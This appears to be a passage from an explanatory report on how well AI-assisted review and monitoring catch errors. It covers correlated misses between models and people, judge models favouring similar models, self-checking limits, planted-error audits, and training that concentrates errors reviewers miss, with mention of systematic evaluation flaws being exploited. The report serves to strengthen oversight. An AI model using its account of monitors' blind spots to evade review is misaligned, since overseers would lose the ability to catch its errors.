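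These results measure the effect of allowing AI, which is smaller than the effect of using it if reviewers ignore the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those allowed to use one. A program that detects AI-written text suggested a much smaller gap: among randomly assigned reviewers, it classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% when AI was allowed. If the rules changed the behaviour of only 13 in 100 reviewers, the trial would show about an eighth of the effect of using AI. The true gap is probably larger, because the program can't detect reviewers who used AI only to understand a paper.

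The trial did not time reviewers. Among survey respondents who had used language models, 76.3% said they spent less time reviewing and 12.5% said more. A similar share, 76.2%, thought the quality of their reviews had improved, but senior reviewers' ratings give this little support. Neither trial counted how many of a paper's flaws reviewers caught.

Some conferences have also tried reviews written entirely by AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at AAAI 2026, where authors received AI reviews alongside human ones. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors and to overemphasise minor issues. The survey measured impressions, so it doesn't show what share of the papers' errors either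 kind of review found.

### Why these measures are not catch rates

The share of a tool's comments that developers act on does not account for the errors the tool missed. In an invented example, two tools review the same 100 pull requests, which contain 40 bugs. Developers act on a comment only if it identifies a real bug, and no two comments identify the same bug.

| | Cautious tool | Talkative tool |
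|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 60 |
| Comments acted on | 15 | 30 |
| Share acted on | 75% | 50% |
| Catch rate | 37.5% | 75% |
| False alarms | 5 | 30 |

The cautious tool has a higher acceptance rate but catches half as many bugs as the other. Acceptance rate is closer to precision, so it helps estimate how much time people will waste on false alarms. It is an imperfect measure even of that, because developers sometimes accept bad advice and reject good advice.

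Longer reviews may contain more criticism or just more words. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

A revert rate counts only errors that someone later discovers and chooses to fix by undoing the change. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pull requests contain an error and reviewers catch 60 of them. If developers discover a quarter of the other 40 within a month and revert a fifth of those, the revert rate is 2 per 1,000. Now suppose the catch rate falls to 40%, so that 60 errors get through. If people also read less of the code after merging and discover only a sixth of those errors, the revert rate is still 2 per 1,000, even though reviewers missed 50% more errors.

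This is a particular risk at a company where people review a smaller share of the code, because people who had reviewed the code might have noticed its errors later. A low revert rate is better evidence against errors that quickly break a product than against security holes or faults that rarely appear.

### Planting errors in ordinary work

A planted-error audit would measure what these records leave out. A team would add known errors to a small random sample of real pull requests and randomly assign the AI tool to some reviewers. It would record how long each review took and whether the reviewer found the error, then remove any remaining planted errors before merging. Including untouched pull requests would show whether the tool also led reviewers to report false alarms. Reviewers should know the audit exists, but not which pull requests it includes.

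Such an audit need not be very large. A team would need about 175 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 45%. The total of 350 is about 5% of the pull requests in an average month at the company He and colleagues studied. The team could then use the minutes saved and the extra errors missed to calculate Lijo's break-even cost of an error for its own work.

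Kim and colleagues cite a test of peer review at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could identify certain flaws. The test is too narrow to estimate how many flaws reviewers catch in general, but it shows that nearly all expert reviewers can miss the same error, a failure that paper acceptances and author satisfaction would not have revealed.

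Errors that people invent, such as the bugs planted in OpenAI's laboratory tests of CriticGPT, may differ from those an AI system makes. To look for shared blind spots, a team could instead reuse mistakes that its coding model made and that were found without AI review, for example through crashes or customer complaints. It could then compare how well reviewers catch these mistakes with a tool built on the same model, a different developer's tool, or no tool.

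Few teams seem to keep records that link what happened during code review to later defects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for long-term studies of this link for AI-authored code, as well as field studies of over-reliance. Records of past defects would still leave out errors that nobody noticed, as METR's labelled transcripts do.

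## Studies of errors that models share

An AI tool can create blind spots in three ways. It may make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks. Reviewers may search less carefully where the tool reports nothing. And if developers train a model on the resulting verdicts, the model may learn to make the errors that reviewers and the tool both miss.

Researchers have measured how far models' mistakes overlap, mostly by comparing models with each other. There is less evidence on whether people search less for errors after seeing an AI's critique. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who saw GPT-4's critique commented on fewer lines of code than those working alone. Contractors working with CriticGPT seldom reported bugs that it had missed. The closest evidence on training comes from models that learned from other models' labels.

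### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose a person misses a share a of the errors when working alone, and a tool misses a share b. The share they both miss is

joint miss rate = a·b + r · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Here r is the correlation between the tool's misses and the person's. If r is zero, the person is no more likely to miss an error that the tool missed than any other error, and the joint miss rate is the product of their separate miss rates.

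If the person misses 30% of errors and the tool misses 20%, the product is 6%. The square root is √(0.21 × 0.16), or about 0.183. At a correlation of 0.5, the pair therefore misses 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. Other correlations give:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of the tool's misses that the person catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 70% |
| 0.16 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.39 | 13% | 34% |
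| 0.50 | 15% | 24% |
| 0.60 | 17% | 15% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 0% |

The tool alone catches 80% of errors. Adding the person raises this to 94% if the two miss errors independently, but only to 85% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation can't exceed 0.76 in this example, because the pair can't miss more errors than the tool misses by itself, and at 0.76 the person adds nothing. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, similarly argues that a pair of AI reviewers checking AI-written code misses about as much as one reviewer alone if their errors are strongly correlated.

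The formula treats the person and the tool as working separately, so it doesn't account for the person searching less after seeing the tool's output. Suppose the tool misses 20 of every 100 errors, and the person would find 14 of those 20 on her own, with her misses independent of the tool's. If seeing the tool's output halves her chance of finding each one, she finds only 7, and the pair misses 13% of all errors instead of 6%. Someone who knew only the two unaided miss rates and the pair's final miss rate would wrongly infer a correlation of about 0.38 between their misses. To distinguish reduced searching from correlated misses, researchers would need to know which errors she finds before and after seeing the tool's output.

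Three of the correlations in the table come from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.39. Kohli converts the average into a number of independent votes:

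effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) · r)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Hard items would make any group of judges fail together, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer scale. Kohli estimated difficulty from how much the 100 people disagreed. A person's misses could correlate with a tool's more or less strongly than two models' misses correlate with each other.

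### Better models make more similar mistakes

Measuring how similar two models are takes more than counting how often they agree, because accurate models agree often even when their errors are independent. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

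CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two nearly undecided models don't count as disagreeing completely just because one leans slightly to A and the other to B. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared.

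Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average, and every question has ten options. If their answers were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. When both were wrong, they would pick the same one of the nine wrong options a ninth of the time, which adds 1% and brings chance agreement to 50%. If the models actually agree 65% of the time, CAPA is (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.3. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

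Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models had higher CAPA values, so their mistakes were more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain most of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

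The researchers also tested whether a model's similarity to its judge affects the marks it receives. Nine models judged short written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so a shared brand does not fully explain the effect.

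The results are correlations on multiple-choice data, and the models tested are older than those now in use. Flaws in a long report or an agent's transcript can take many more forms than a wrong multiple-choice answer, so two models may differ more in which flaws they miss. They could also miss the same kind of flaw for reasons that multiple-choice tests don't reveal.

CAPA rises when two models answer the same questions correctly, as well as when they make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated the mistakes by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

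| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so not all of the gap is evidence that models reason alike. However, agreement varied with the models' origins. Sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm, after adjustment for accuracy and, on HuggingFace, other model features. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace.

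Higher accuracy was separately associated with more agreement on shared errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 13.5 percentage points of the questions both got wrong. This was roughly six times the effect of sharing a developer. Models from different developers can also be almost identical in practice. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

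Two models giving the same wrong answer is a bigger problem for review than merely failing on the same question, because a critic that shares the wrong answer will find nothing to criticise. A different wrong answer would at least give it a reason to object. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge model marked answers correct when they matched its own mistakes, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

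### Judges that fail in the same places

The leaderboard questions had fixed answers, whereas reviewers often judge open-ended work against a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied this kind of judging with recent models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted rating and write no text. This difference in design gave some reason to expect that decision models would make different mistakes from ordinary language-model judges.

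The judges rated 5,003 combinations of a piece of work and a criterion that humans had already rated. The researchers then took Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets, and checked how three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had rated the same items. Of the 252 ratings, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors had been independent. The models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

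The expected figures are high because they allow for a judge's general habits. Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often each model gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and human rating. A judge that is harsh on every essay would repeat many harsh errors by chance, so the study treats only errors above the expected figure as evidence of shared mistakes on particular items.

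Using a more expensive model from each developer changed little. These models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. With more reasoning effort, models did not repeat Jev's errors less often either. The one clear exception was a set of learners' essays, on which the other models repeated the Decider's confident errors no more often than expected.

The overlap also limits the accuracy of a common money-saving setup, in which a cheap judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger one. This setup can beat the stronger judge only on items that the cheap judge gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, there were few such items. The setup often cut costs by more than half, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using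 the test items.

Some of the apparent errors may not be mistakes. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which would lead every judge to differ from them in the same direction. The study therefore shows strong agreement between models against the human majority, but is weaker evidence that the models miss clear-cut flaws.

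The studies by Goel and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Rao and Callison-Burch, and Kohli all compared models with other models. None had a person review work with AI assistance, so they cannot show how many shared errors a person would catch or how long that would take.

### Models can find some of their own flaws

A critic built from the same model that wrote an answer can still find some of the mistakes in it. For example, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors when McAleese and colleagues rechecked ChatGPT answers that had been rated "flawless".

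One explanation is that recognising a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models generally do better when they choose among several of their own answers than when they answer once. Choosing helps only if at least one answer avoids the mistake.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether self-criticism improves with scale. They had models of five sizes criticise their own summaries, and human labellers judged whether the critiques were helpful. Labellers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with less than 15% for the worst. Even so, the better models wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries more often, so their ability to criticise had improved faster than their summaries had become harder to criticise.

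The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as arithmetic, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a general law. They also did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely. Human labellers decided which critiques were helpful, so a flaw that neither they nor the model could see did not count as a failure.

The same study asked whether a model explains every flaw it can detect. The researchers compared three abilities by having a model write two answers to a question and measuring the quality of the one chosen in each of these ways:

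- **Generating:** pick an answer at random, which gives the model's ordinary quality.
- **Detecting:** pick the answer that the model itself scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Explaining:** have the model criticise both answers, and pick the one whose valid criticisms are less severe according to a person.

Suppose random choice gives a perfect answer 40% of the time, explaining raises this to 45%, and detecting raises it to 50%. The five-point gap between detecting and explaining would suggest that the model's score reflects some flaws that its critiques don't mention.

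Detecting and explaining both beat random choice, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Detecting beat explaining on summaries and on a logic puzzle in which the model had to make every part of a formula true, and the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Explaining beat detecting on addition and reading comprehension.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not express in critiques. A model's score for an answer may instead reflect clues other than flaws, such as the style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. A tool could show the reviewer which answers scored badly but received no useful critique, so that she can look for flaws in them herself.

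### Why self-checking adds less to stronger models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much checking improves a model's answers. In their set-up, one model solves a problem and another accepts or rejects the solution, and the solver tries again until the checker accepts. With unlimited attempts, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted answers that are right. The benefit is therefore

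gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are right, 22 points more than without the checker. If the checker shares most of the solver's mistakes, and so accepts 80% of wrong answers but still 90% of right ones, it accepts 32 wrong answers. Then only 63% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 3 points.

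Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

The researchers suggest that strong models already do much of their self-checking before they answer. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1 to 2% from older families. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, most of those left in its answer are ones it can't. This would explain how a model can be good at finding its own mistakes but poor at reviewing its finished work.

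These experiments used problems with definite answers and did not measure human review time. The cross-family advantage is compatible with the finding that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes. Two strong models from different developers may share many mistakes, but still fewer than two copies of the same model do.

### How training can concentrate what reviewers miss

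Training a model on assisted verdicts creates a further problem because it changes which errors the model makes. In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers. The reviewer and her tool catch 85 and miss 15, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. Developers then train the model on the pair's verdicts, which removes 80% of the errors of the kinds the pair can recognise.

| | Before training | After, if misses are bad luck | After, if misses are a blind spot |
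|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 answers | 100 | 20 | 32 |
| Errors the pair misses | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 85% | 53% |

A reviewer and a tool might together catch 85 of a model's 100 errors and miss 15. If the misses were random, the pair catches similar errors often enough for training on its reviews to reduce every kind. If all 15 belong to a kind the pair never recognises, training would not reduce them. The model might then improve to 32 errors, of which the pair catches 17. Its catch rate would have fallen from 85% to 53%, although neither the reviewer nor the tool had become worse. The total number of errors could even rise if an answer with an unseen error looks better than a correct one, because training would then reward the error.

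McAleese and colleagues warn that systematic flaws in human evaluation could lead to dangerous models if training exploits them strongly. They did not train ChatGPT on assisted verdicts, so their experiments don't show how often this would happen.

Some evidence suggests that a model trained on another model's labels does not simply copy that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average, even though some of the labels were wrong. They correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the smaller model got wrong but the larger model could answer when trained on correct labels.

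The larger models also improved more when their mistakes differed from those of the smaller model. This is a concern for review tools, because a critic built from the audited model is likely to share more of its mistakes than an unrelated critic would. However, the labels came from small models, not people using a tool, and each label was a choice among fixed options. The experiment supports the idea that similarity limits what a model can learn from its supervisor, but it does not measure the effect of assisted review.

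### A critic from another developer

The most obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to use a critic from a different developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One reviewer was the same Claude model in a fresh session, where it could not see the conversation that had produced the work. Another was OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

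| Reviews of each item | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on 29 of the items | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by each, on the same 29 items | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Replacing the second Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 helped significantly. But one review from each model was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so much of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, were no better overall than Claude's.

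The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Claude's review missed 94 and GPT-5.4's missed 86, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. Some of this correlation may come from errors that were hard for any reviewer, but it shows that using a model from a different developer does not make the second review independent.

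A different model also raises different false alarms. Fewer than 30% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real flaws already in the work. Reviewer models from outside Anthropic sometimes reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because they hadn't seen it in training. A person would have to check these claims, and Song did not measure how long that would take.

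The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. The work was in Korean, and the software matched findings to planted errors by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors. In the main comparison, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while GPT-5.4 wrote mostly in Korean, so the software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. Claude's results also varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors found per set of reviews. The experiment gives moderate support for adding a strong critic from another developer, but doesn't establish how much of the benefit comes from the difference in developer.

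A second model can't catch violations of a rule that neither model has learned. Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short programs that followed specialised rules, and had four models review each program five times. One bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught it every time, while the other three models never did, and Claude repeatedly presented the swapped values as correct. All four models missed another bug in every review, which broke a rule about which medical codes may describe a patient's main diagnosis.

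Zietsman had written tests in advance from the correct rules, and they caught all five bugs. The comparison favours the tests because Zietsman knew where the bugs were, and five programs are far too few for a reliable rate. It still shows why a source outside the models can matter more than another opinion. Human reviewers also benefit, because they can check a program against a written rule they didn't already know.

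Two other studies take the same approach and target errors that judges tend to miss together. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges detected only about 45 to 63% of the errors in AI-written programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. Adding hints from a rule-based checker raised this to 74% for the best combination. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for verdicts in which several judges have probably missed the same false claim, and checks those verdicts against evidence. Neither result measures how long a person spends reviewing.

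### Reviewing before seeing the tool's output

Using a different critic doesn't make the reviewer search harder. If she reviews the work first and writes down her findings, what the tool fails to flag can't influence her search. In the earlier example with independent misses, she would find 14 instead of 7 of the 20 errors that the tool misses, and the pair would miss 6% of the errors rather than 13%.

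This remedy doesn't remove shared mistakes. If her misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the tool's, the pair still misses about 15%, however carefully she keeps the two reviews apart. She must also avoid deleting a correct finding because the tool doesn't repeat it, which would be the same over-reliance seen in the fact-checking experiments, but at a later stage.

Reviewing first loses most of the time the tool could save, so it suits work where a missed error has serious consequences, or a small random sample of ordinary work.

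Separate reviews also let a team measure how much the person's misses overlap with the tool's. Suppose a team plants 100 errors, of which the person misses 30, the tool misses 20 and both miss 15. Chance alone would produce 6 joint misses, so the excess is 9, or 0.09 of all the errors. Dividing this by 0.183, the product of the two standard deviations, gives a correlation of about 0.49. If the person then reviews another set with the tool's output in view and the pair misses 22 of 100 similar errors, the 7 additional misses suggest that she is searching less carefully or dropping correct findings. With so few errors, chance could explain a difference of this size, so a real test would need more errors.

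### Reading what the tool did not flag

Reading a random sample of unflagged items can reveal errors whatever the reason the tool missed them. But it takes a lot of reading to find rare ones. In the earlier screening example, the scanner left 9,425 of 10,000 transcripts unflagged, and 20 of those contained the behaviour the team was looking for. If a reviewer reads 300 of them at random, each bad transcript has a 3.2% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one is

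1 − (1 − 300/9,425)²⁰ ≈ 48%

At ten minutes per transcript, reading the sample would take her 50 hours, and it is slightly more likely than not to contain no bad transcripts. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, she would need to read about 1,310 transcripts. That would take 218 hours, more than twice the 96 hours the flagged transcripts took.

These figures assume that she recognises the behaviour whenever she sees it. If she misses 30% of cases, her chance of finding one in 300 transcripts falls to about 36%. She should also read the sample without help from the scanner's model, because a summary from that model could leave out evidence the scanner overlooked.

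A clean sample still limits how many bad transcripts the scanner could have missed. If 300 random transcripts contain no bad ones, the team can be 95% confident that there are no more than about 93 among the 9,425. The scanner found 80, so its catch rate could be as low as 80 ÷ 173, or 46%. This is a weak guarantee for a scanner whose true catch rate is 80%, but if the scanner had missed 200 bad transcripts, the sample would almost certainly have included at least one.

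Random reading therefore works best against blind spots for common kinds of error. For rarer kinds, a team could run another developer's scanner over the unflagged transcripts and read more of those it flags, while giving each of the rest a known chance of selection, as in two-stage sampling. The team shouldn't choose only transcripts on which the first scanner was uncertain. On the datasets of graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, the language-model judges repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, and a sample of uncertain cases would leave those out.
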